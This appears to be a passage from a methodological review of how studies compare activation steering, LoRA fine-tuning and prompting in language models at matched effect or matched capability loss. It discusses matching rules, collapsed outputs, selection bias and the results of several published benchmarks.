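Under a criterion set before data collection, two penalties counted as equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 3 points of zero. The combined INT8 result meets this criterion. The NF4 result is inconclusive because its interval runs from a penalty 6.7 points smaller to one 3.3 points larger. No single model's results were precise enough in either format. The study has so far reported only three of the twelve planned combinations of model and behaviour, so it presents even the INT8 result as descriptive.

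### Why Mistral's baseline matters

Steering appeared to reduce Mistral's accuracy by 8 points less in NF4 than in FP16. However, even without steering, the 4-bit model's accuracy in the sentiment experiment was only 35.1 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent in FP16. Quantisation reduced the other models' accuracy far less.

A weaker model has less accuracy to lose. If steering removed a tenth of a model's accuracy, Mistral would lose 5.4 points in FP16 and 3.5 in NF4, even though the two versions would be equally robust in relative terms. The study offers this as part of the explanation.

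The low baseline is unlikely to explain all of the 8-point difference between steering's effects in FP16 and in 4-bit. Steering lowered the score by at most about 5 points in FP16, so a difference of 8 points implies that the steered 4-bit model solved slightly more problems than the unsteered one. A low baseline can shrink a drop towards zero but cannot turn it into a gain. Chance may account for the rest, since the interval is also compatible with a difference of only 2.4 points.

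A developer who looked only at the drops in score at matched behaviour might choose the 4-bit Mistral, although quantisation had lowered its score far more than steering had. This problem arises only when steering and fine-tuning start from different models or precisions, for example if a team steers a 16-bit model but fine-tunes a 4-bit version to save memory. The team would then have to report the scores of both unmodified models alongside the drops.

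### How matching failed on response length

The same rule broke down in the experiment on reasoning length. *Steering Under Compression* measured length as the median number of tokens in replies that ended properly. If none did, it recorded a length of zero, so a collapsed model looked like one that had followed an instruction to be extremely brief.

The rule sets its target from the score farthest from the baseline, and zero was often the farthest. Qwen's typical reply was 203 tokens long without steering and 258 at α = 40. The longer reply is 55 tokens from the baseline, while a recorded length of zero is 203 tokens from it. With f at one half, the formula gives

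E* = 203 + 0.5 × (0 − 203) = 101.5

The coefficients in this part of the sweep were meant to lengthen replies, but the target was 101.5, half the original length. The length curve reached that target only as it fell to zero, between the last coefficient that gave usable replies and the first at which every reply failed. Interpolation therefore selected a coefficient in the range where replies were breaking down.

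Under the rule, the extreme for Qwen, Llama and Gemma was the collapse. For Mistral it was a peak at which the surviving replies were running on towards the length limit. In all 60 runs, every match at f = 0.5 fell on the edge of collapse. The average capability loss was 8 points where fewer than 5 per cent of replies failed at the settings on either side of a match, and 53 points where at least 30 per cent failed. The 53-point loss mostly reflects the broken output and is a poor measure of how much capability a model loses when it is made to write longer answers.

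The study repaired the rule by censoring, which here means removing unreliable settings before choosing the target. It dropped every coefficient at which more than 10 per cent of replies had failed, then took the largest remaining effect as the extreme. With Qwen's figures, the target becomes

E* = 203 + 0.5 × (258 − 203) = 230.5

which the model reaches with usable text. Under the original rule, between none and two of each model's five FP16 runs had passed the cost limit. After censoring, between three and five did. The matched coefficients also became more consistent, and for Qwen their standard deviation fell from 18 to 8.

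With the repaired rule, longer reasoning lowered accuracy in FP16 by 0.6 points for Qwen and by about 2 points for each of the other three models. In INT8, Llama's accuracy fell by an average of 23 points, but the drop varied so much between runs that the average means little. The estimates for Qwen and Gemma also depend heavily on interpolation, because the study had measured GSM8K accuracy around the faulty matches. A conclusive result would need new measurements near the corrected matches.

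For shorter reasoning, no version of the rule produced a match, because the models collapsed before they reached even the lowest target.

Any score that takes a fixed value when the output collapses can cause this failure. Fine-tuning with too high a learning rate can also ruin a model's output, so the 10 per cent limit would have to apply to both methods. A team should still report the failure rates, since a method that reaches the target with 9 per cent of its replies broken is worse than one that reaches it with none broken.

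### Fixing the capability cost instead

A team can also reverse the comparison by setting a limit on capability loss and finding the largest effect each intervention produces within it. This suits a developer who knows how much loss is acceptable but has no target effect.

Wang and colleagues used this design for unlearning, which aims to make a model lose specific knowledge. Simple gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the targeted text less probable, seemed very effective at this but also destroyed nearly everything the model was meant to keep. Wang and colleagues scaled back each method's weight change until the model recovered most of its other knowledge, then compared how much of the targeted knowledge was still missing.

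The scores measure how readily a model reproduces a text. Before unlearning, Llama 2 7B scored 0.77 on the 5 per cent of the data it was meant to forget. After the adjustment, it scored 0.70 with gradient ascent and 0.11 with NPO, a method meant to prevent wholesale damage to the model. Gradient ascent had appeared more effective because it was applied much more strongly. But when the target was 1 per cent of the data, gradient ascent removed more than NPO even after the adjustment.

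Comparing two methods at a single budget may not be enough. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from an American bar exam with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers. With a permitted loss of 2 points, supervised fine-tuning improved the exam score by 7.3 points and self-distillation by 8.6. With a permitted loss of 3 points, supervised fine-tuning still gained 7.3, but self-distillation gained 18.5, so the gap between the methods grew from 1.3 points to 11.2.

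### How steering performs within a capability budget

Raj applied the budget design to steering alone. He steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in both directions on four models, which gives 56 combinations. For each combination, he chose the coefficient with the largest effect among those that kept losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within 1, 3 or 5 points. He then tested that coefficient on questions he had not used to choose it.

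A chosen setting passed if the effect was still clearly above zero and the loss on each of the three tests was still within the allowed limit, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates leave out combinations where the best permitted choice was not to steer. At a budget of 1 point, this happened in 32 of the 56 combinations, and steering was confirmed as usable in only 9 of the 56, or 16 per cent.

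The average effect across all nonzero settings was nearly the same on the new data (0.124) as on the selection data (0.125). Of the 24 settings chosen under the 1-point budget, 23 still had a clear effect, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss.

Raj cautions that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect the strictness of the statistical test. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose steering does no harm on average but changes whether the model is right on 4 per cent of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses. The standard error is √(0.04/1,500), or about 0.5 points, so the lower end of the 95 per cent interval lies about 1 point below zero. A harmless intervention would then fail a 1-point budget about half the time. Testing more questions would separate real losses from noise.

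### Losses and effects outside the original tests

Keeping within the 3-point limit did not protect other abilities. Raj tested the settings chosen under that limit on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6 per cent on Wikipedia articles.

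One possible reason is that steering acts on many successive tokens when the model writes out a GSM8K solution, but not when it answers an MMLU question. Joshi and colleagues found a similar contrast after fine-tuning. A budget for either method should therefore include at least one test that requires written answers.

The effect can also change with the form of the test. Raj had used two-option questions to choose the settings. He then asked for open-ended answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, and another language model rated how strongly they showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

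| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering in either direction raised the hallucination score. These ratings are less certain than the multiple-choice results, because Raj did not check the judge against human raters. He also had to leave out 12 of 288 sets of answers because each contained a reply that never ended.

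Changing the topic can also weaken the effect. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either language research or politics and tested each on the other subject. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5 per cent of that effect on the other.

These results support a serious objection to matching. A steering vector and a LoRA could have the same effect on two-option questions about politics but quite different effects on written answers about other topics. A comparison of their side effects would then be correct for the original test but misleading for the intended use. A team can reduce this risk by matching on the kind of output users will see, then checking the two models on other measures of the same behaviour. If the models differ on one of those measures, the team can match again on it and see whether the same method still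 has smaller side effects.

### Methods that share no effect

Matching is impossible if the methods' effects don't overlap. Tang and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared subtracting a steering vector from the original model during generation with adding the same vector during fine-tuning on data that taught the unwanted trait.

The original models showed the traits at rates of 4 to 34 per cent. Subtracting the vector pushed these rates below 6 per cent. Fine-tuning without a vector raised them to between 89 and 100 per cent, and adding the vector during training only partly prevented the increase. Tang and colleagues concluded that they could not calibrate the two methods to produce the same level of the trait.

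The gap arose partly because the methods started from different models. If the team had also subtracted the vector from the fine-tuned models, both methods would have reduced the same trait from the same high level, and their ranges might have overlapped.

In other cases, one method cannot produce the effect at all. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compared activation steering with a method that guides generation using a predictor of the model's later behaviour. With QwQ-32B, the predictor-based method worked in one set-up where activation steering did not. A team can report this result as a difference in maximal effect, but it has no basis for comparing the two methods' efficiency.

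### Choosing settings on the test data

A matched comparison involves many choices, and chance can affect the result through each of them. Suppose ten fine-tuned models reach the chosen effect and all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent. If the team tests each on a separate set of 200 questions, the standard error of each score is 2.8 points, and the highest score will on average be about 4.4 points above the true accuracy. Testing the highest-scoring model on new questions removes this bias.

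The bias affects the two methods unequally. Fine-tuning has more settings to adjust, so a team may try 50 fine-tuned models and only ten steered ones. Picking the apparent best of 50 exaggerates performance more than picking the apparent best of ten, so fine-tuning could look more efficient for that reason alone.

Joshi and colleagues had only 97 test examples for tool use, too few to divide, so they used the same examples to select and evaluate models. For their other tasks they used separate sets. They report that using all the data for both purposes led to the same qualitative conclusions, but their largest differences in forgetting were several points or more. When methods differ by only one or two points, as in the worked example, the choice of data could change which method appears better.

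## How published comparisons of steering, fine-tuning and prompting set strength

Researchers who compare steering with fine-tuning or prompting have used several rules to choose each method's settings. *Mind the Performance Gap* ran a steering tool at its default strength. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran each steering method at the strength with the best overall score. *Don't Lose Focus* built steering vectors and trained a LoRA on equal numbers of examples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* measured effects and side effects over a wide range of strengths. Wu and Summa compared steering and LoRA on an image model, at settings where both preserved a picture's content about equally well.

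Most of the language-model studies tried many strengths of steering but only one version of each competing method.

| Study | Steering | Fine-tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Performance Gap* | One strength | Not tested | One prompt per behaviour |
| Wu and colleagues | Best of 14 strengths for each concept | One configuration per method | One prompt per concept |
| *Don't Lose Focus* | Strength with the highest steering score | One LoRA configuration, several training set sizes | Not tested |
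| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | 5 to 14 strengths for most methods | One configuration per method | Two prompts per concept |
| Wu and Summa | Several scales | Several multipliers on a trained LoRA | Not tested |

### One default strength

*Mind the Performance Gap* tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. When a developer types a request such as "be funny", the tool generates texts that do and don't fit the request, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and gives those features new values. The study compared Auto Steer with putting the request in the prompt, and with doing both. It used 14 requests on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions in writing. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each answer fitted the request from 1 to 5. The table shows the changes relative to the unmodified models.

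| Model | Method | Effect (rating points) | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Prompting | +0.20 | +2.1 |
| 8B | Auto Steer | +0.56 | −17.8 |
| 8B | Both | +1.08 | −11.2 |
| 70B | Prompting | +0.02 | +1.4 |
| 70B | Auto Steer | +0.48 | −12.1 |
| 70B | Both | +0.24 | −6.5 |

Prompting preserved accuracy, but it changed the ratings so little that the result is almost no evidence of how much accuracy a larger change would lose. The study did not test whether a stronger prompt could match Auto Steer's effect with a much smaller loss of accuracy, or whether a weaker Auto Steer setting could match the prompt's effect with no loss.

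In one comparison on the smaller model, the combination had about twice the effect of Auto Steer alone and lost less accuracy, so it was conclusively better. On the larger model, it had about half the effect and about half the accuracy loss, which could simply mean that it was applied at a lower strength.

The same default strength also had very different effects across the 14 requests, so an average over them combines unlike cases. The unmodified models already sounded diplomatic when they answered exam questions, with ratings of 4.0 to 4.6, so steering could add little. With steering, the 8B model still answered 60.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Humour ratings started at 1.0 and rose a great deal, but accuracy fell to 32.2 per cent and most of the text was barely coherent.

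The study notes that the default strength might also explain why the smaller model lost more. The figures still show what a developer would get from the tool without adjusting it.

Cao and colleagues report that steering generally caused more severe emergent misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code, but they base this on experiments with a single coefficient, α = 3. Their steering vector was the average shift that fine-tuning had produced in the activations, so this coefficient added three times that shift. They found that misalignment rose with the coefficient at first, then fell as the output degenerated. With a smaller coefficient, fine-tuning might have looked more harmful than steering.

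### The best overall score

Wu and colleagues wanted a benchmark that could compare many methods on hundreds of concepts. They took 500 concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder features and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B to follow everyday instructions while each method pushed them to bring in a concept. A language model then gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

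overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero.

For each concept, they generated replies to ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to find the strength with the best overall score and the other five to evaluate it, which prevents a lucky choice of strength from inflating the score. But five replies per strength are few for choosing among 14 strengths, so the procedure probably missed the best one for many concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to choose, so they avoided these errors but also didn't benefit from being adjusted separately for each concept.

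A method's best overall score doesn't depend on how its strengths are labelled, but different combinations of intended effect and unwanted side effects can have the same score.

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The reply in the first row stays on topic but only hints at the concept. The reply in the second row gets the same score for expressing the concept clearly while barely addressing the instruction. An ordinary unsteered reply and a fluent reply about the wrong subject both score zero. Choosing the strength with the best overall score therefore sets a different effect for each method, and we cannot tell from the score how much of a gap between methods comes from efficiency and how much from dose.

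Averaged over the models and layers, prompting scored 0.89 and LoRA 0.62. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction from examples, scored 0.54, and ordinary difference-of-means steering scored 0.24. Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still far behind prompting and fine-tuning.

The comparison with fine-tuning also depends on how one classifies LoReFT, which freezes the model's weights and learns a low-rank change to its activations. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, while *Does Steering Break Your Model?* counts it as steering. LoReFT scored 0.74 and beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning wherever Wu and colleagues tested them together, so under the second classification the best steering method in the benchmark outperformed conventional fine-tuning.

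Wu and colleagues also plotted the concept score against the relevance score as the strength varied. Relevance fell steadily with every steering method. At any level of relevance, ReFT-r1 expressed the concept most strongly. This result is more informative than the overall scores because it doesn't depend on how the harmonic mean weighs the intended effect against side effects, but the plot leaves out prompting and fine-tuning.

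### The same number of training examples

*Don't Lose Focus* compares LoRA with SKOP, a steering method that acts on the queries, the vectors an attention layer uses to select which earlier tokens to draw on. SKOP removes the parts of a steering vector that would pull attention away from tokens the model relies on. The study used the same number of truthfulness examples to build the steering vectors and to train a LoRA, and repeated this with increasingly large datasets. SKOP made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful than LoRA did at every dataset size. As the number of examples grew, SKOP's average score on four capability tests stayed fairly stable, while LoRA's fell steadily.

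Additional examples make a steering vector's direction more accurate, but the developer sets its strength separately. The study chose the strength with the highest steering score. For LoRA, more examples mean more training steps unless the developer reduces the number of passes or enlarges the batches, so the decline in LoRA's capability scores may reflect the additional training. The study used one LoRA configuration, with rank 16 on the query and key matrices, and describes it as a reference point, not an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning.

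The budget was also less equal than it looks, because SKOP needs a separate calibration set to find out which tokens matter, and those examples (4,000 by default) don't count towards the total. A quarter of them came from GSM8K, one of the four capability tests. The overlap can't explain the whole result, since calibration sets without mathematics still gave average capability scores of 43 to 52, compared with 27 for the same kind of steering without SKOP. But a developer could also have mixed such examples into LoRA's training data to limit forgetting.

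The study's main results include other steering methods. The capability scores below are averaged over four tests and experiments with four target behaviours, including truthfulness.

| Method | Truthfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Query steering without SKOP | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |

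Contrastive activation addition had a larger effect than LoRA on all four behaviours but lower scores on all four capability tests, so the results don't show which is more efficient. The two kinds of query steering are much easier to compare because their effects were nearly the same on truthfulness and similar on the other three behaviours, although the study did not set out to match them. Ordinary query steering lost 33 points of capability, while SKOP lost 4.

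The amount of training data can change which method scores higher. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* trained methods on 24 or 144 labelled examples per concept and measured the gain in the same overall score that Wu and colleagues used. On Gemma 2 9B with 24 examples, difference-of-means steering gained 0.21 and LoRA 0.09. With 144 examples, LoRA gained 0.69 and difference-of-means steering 0.35. The two experiments differed slightly in how the model generated its replies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A developer with only a few examples might reasonably prefer the steering vector, but the results don't show that it is more efficient at a given effect.

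### Curves over many strengths

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, a set of tests for comparing methods over their whole range of strengths. The study covered 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It defined the effect as the rise in the concept score, again from 0 to 2, and measured eleven side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency
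- knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- following exact instructions, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

To combine the eleven side-effect measures, the study divided the loss on each measure by that measure's range and averaged the results. A composite side effect of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of 10 per cent of their ranges. The study ran most steering methods at 14 strengths. The main plots show composite side effect against effect and stop at each method's maximum effect, so they leave out strengths that do more damage for less effect.

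On both models, any activation steering method that had a larger effect than prompting also had larger side effects. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a direction at every layer and adjusts how strongly to apply it to each token. At the strength that gave its best overall score, it raised the concept score by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

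The result could depend on giving the eleven side effects equal weight, so the study recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. It checked how often any other method, at any strength, had a larger effect and smaller side effects than prompting. With weights drawn evenly from all possible combinations, this happened in fewer than 0.2 per cent of cases on both models. The figure rose to 11 per cent on the 2B model and 8 per cent on the 9B model when a few side effects received most of the weight. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects may find a steering method that beats prompting.

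However, prompting contributes only one point to each plot. The finding shows that no steering method beat this point on both axes. It doesn't show that prompting would have smaller side effects at an effect of 0.5 or 1.3, because the study never adjusted the prompt to produce those effects.

Prompts also vary in strength, as a second, simpler prompt in the study shows. For the main prompt, a language model wrote separate instructions for each concept. The simpler one used a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. On 50 concepts with Gemma 2 9B, the main prompt had an effect of 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04, while the simple prompt had an effect of 1.45 and lowered relevance by 0.51. Researchers could write a series of prompts, from a mild suggestion to an emphatic order, and plot a curve for prompting too.

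LoRA also appears as one point, since the study tested it only at a factor of 1. Each adapter had rank 4 and trained on 72 examples for 24 passes, or 48 steps at the stated batch size. The 9B model had a higher learning rate than the 2B model (0.005 versus 0.0009) but showed a smaller effect. Saving checkpoints or scaling the finished weight change would have produced a curve. Xu and colleagues did vary the strength of both LoRA and steering, but their utility score does not measure performance on capability tests.

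### Near-equal effects in the SteerScope data

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* also allows some comparisons at nearly the same effect. For an experiment on other languages, it set each method to the strength with its best overall score and reported effects and losses separately. The table shows two pairs of methods on Gemma 2 2B with English prompts. RePS learns its steering direction from preferences between answers, while FLAS uses a separate network that reads a description of the concept and moves the activations in several steps. Losses of relevance and fluency are in points on the same scale from 0 to 2.

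| Method | Factor | Effect | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1 | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| RePS | 14 | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 |
| LoRA | 1 | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| FLAS | 2.5 | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 |

Prompting and RePS had almost the same effect, but RePS lost more than four times as much relevance as prompting. LoRA and FLAS were also nearly equal in effect, but FLAS lost more than twice as much relevance as LoRA. The small differences in effect can't explain these gaps, because in each pair the method with the slightly larger effect had the smaller losses. Each figure is an average over 1,000 replies, so differences of 0.37 in relevance are unlikely to be due to chance.

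The factors would not have helped find these pairs. Setting the factor to 1 for all four methods would have left prompting and LoRA unchanged, weakened FLAS considerably and run RePS below the lowest factor the study tried.

On Gemma 2 9B, four methods had effects between 1.22 and 1.25 but lost different amounts of relevance. S-PSR (a version of A-PSR that acts on one layer) lost 0.33, LoReFT 0.39, HyperSteer 0.44 and ReFT-r1 0.91. ReFT-r1 had the best overall score of the steering methods in the earlier benchmark, which did not yet include S-PSR or HyperSteer.

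Steering also did better than prompting in one of these comparisons. On the 9B model, A-PSR had an effect of 1.41, close to the simple prompt's 1.45, but it lowered relevance by 0.20, compared with 0.51 for the prompt. The prompt did better on fluency, raising it by 0.03, while A-PSR lowered it by 0.10. Whether prompting beats steering can therefore depend on which prompt the researchers choose and which side effect they measure.

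On the 9B model, LoRA and the steering method A-PSR had nearly equal losses of relevance (0.19 and 0.20) and of fluency (0.10 for both), but A-PSR had an effect of 1.41 and LoRA only 0.82. On the 2B model, LoRA had clearly smaller losses than the steering method FLAS at the same effect. Because the first comparison favours steering and the second favours LoRA, neither supports a general ranking of steering and fine-tuning. Both also involve only one LoRA configuration per model, and a better-tuned LoRA might do better.

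An overall score would have hidden some of these differences. On the 2B model, A-PSR raised the overall score by 0.95 and the main prompt raised it by 0.84. A-PSR had a larger effect (1.31 compared with 0.96) but lost more than four times as much relevance. It scored higher because the harmonic mean favors the larger effect, and another developer might prefer the prompt.

Two methods matched in strength on English prompts may need to be matched again for other languages. On the 2B model, the average effect of LoRA across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish was 1.12, slightly higher than in English, while the average effect of FLAS fell from 1.06 in English to 0.47. FLAS also reduced the relevance of responses less in these languages than in English, probably in part because its effect was weaker.

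### Equal content preservation in an image model

Wu and Summa's study is unusually useful here because they varied the strength of both steering and LoRA, although they worked with images, not text. They trained both methods toward an Art Nouveau style for 5,000 steps, with 0.8 to 0.9 million trained parameters each. They measured content preservation as the similarity between the modified image and the original, where 1 means identical, and style shift as the increase in similarity to real Art Nouveau images. They then paired settings with similar content preservation.

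| Steering scale | LoRA multiplier | Content, steering | Content, LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

This design matches the methods on content preservation and compares their style shifts. Steering shifted the style 33, 41 and 80 per cent more than LoRA did. The match is loose in the last row, where steering changed the picture more. Linear interpolation between the last two steering results gives a style shift of about 0.042 at LoRA's level of content preservation, which would reduce steering's advantage there from 80 to about 67 per cent.

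Steering is also more efficient in this experiment when the two methods are compared at equal effect. LoRA would reach steering's style shift of 0.0240 at a multiplier of about 0.72, again using linear interpolation between the measured points. Its content preservation would then be about 0.88, compared with 0.93 for steering.

The conversion rate between the steering scale and the LoRA multiplier depends on which effect the team matches. In all three rows, which match damage, the scale is exactly twice the multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.5 corresponds to a scale of 1. If the team matches style shift instead, the same multiplier corresponds to a scale of only about 0.7. Both rates look nearly constant over this range, but a developer who calls two settings "equally strong" would still have to specify whether that means equal damage or equal style shift.

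The measure of content preservation is imperfect because a successful change of style also makes the new picture less similar to the original, so some of the measured loss of content is intended. The two methods also differ in when they act, as well as where. An image model of this kind starts from noise and refines it over many steps, settling the layout early and the texture late. Wu and Summa applied steering mainly in the late steps and found that this timing was critical for preserving content at high scales. An ordinary LoRA acts at every step. Much of steering's advantage may come from its timing, which the researchers could test by switching the LoRA on only in the late steps.
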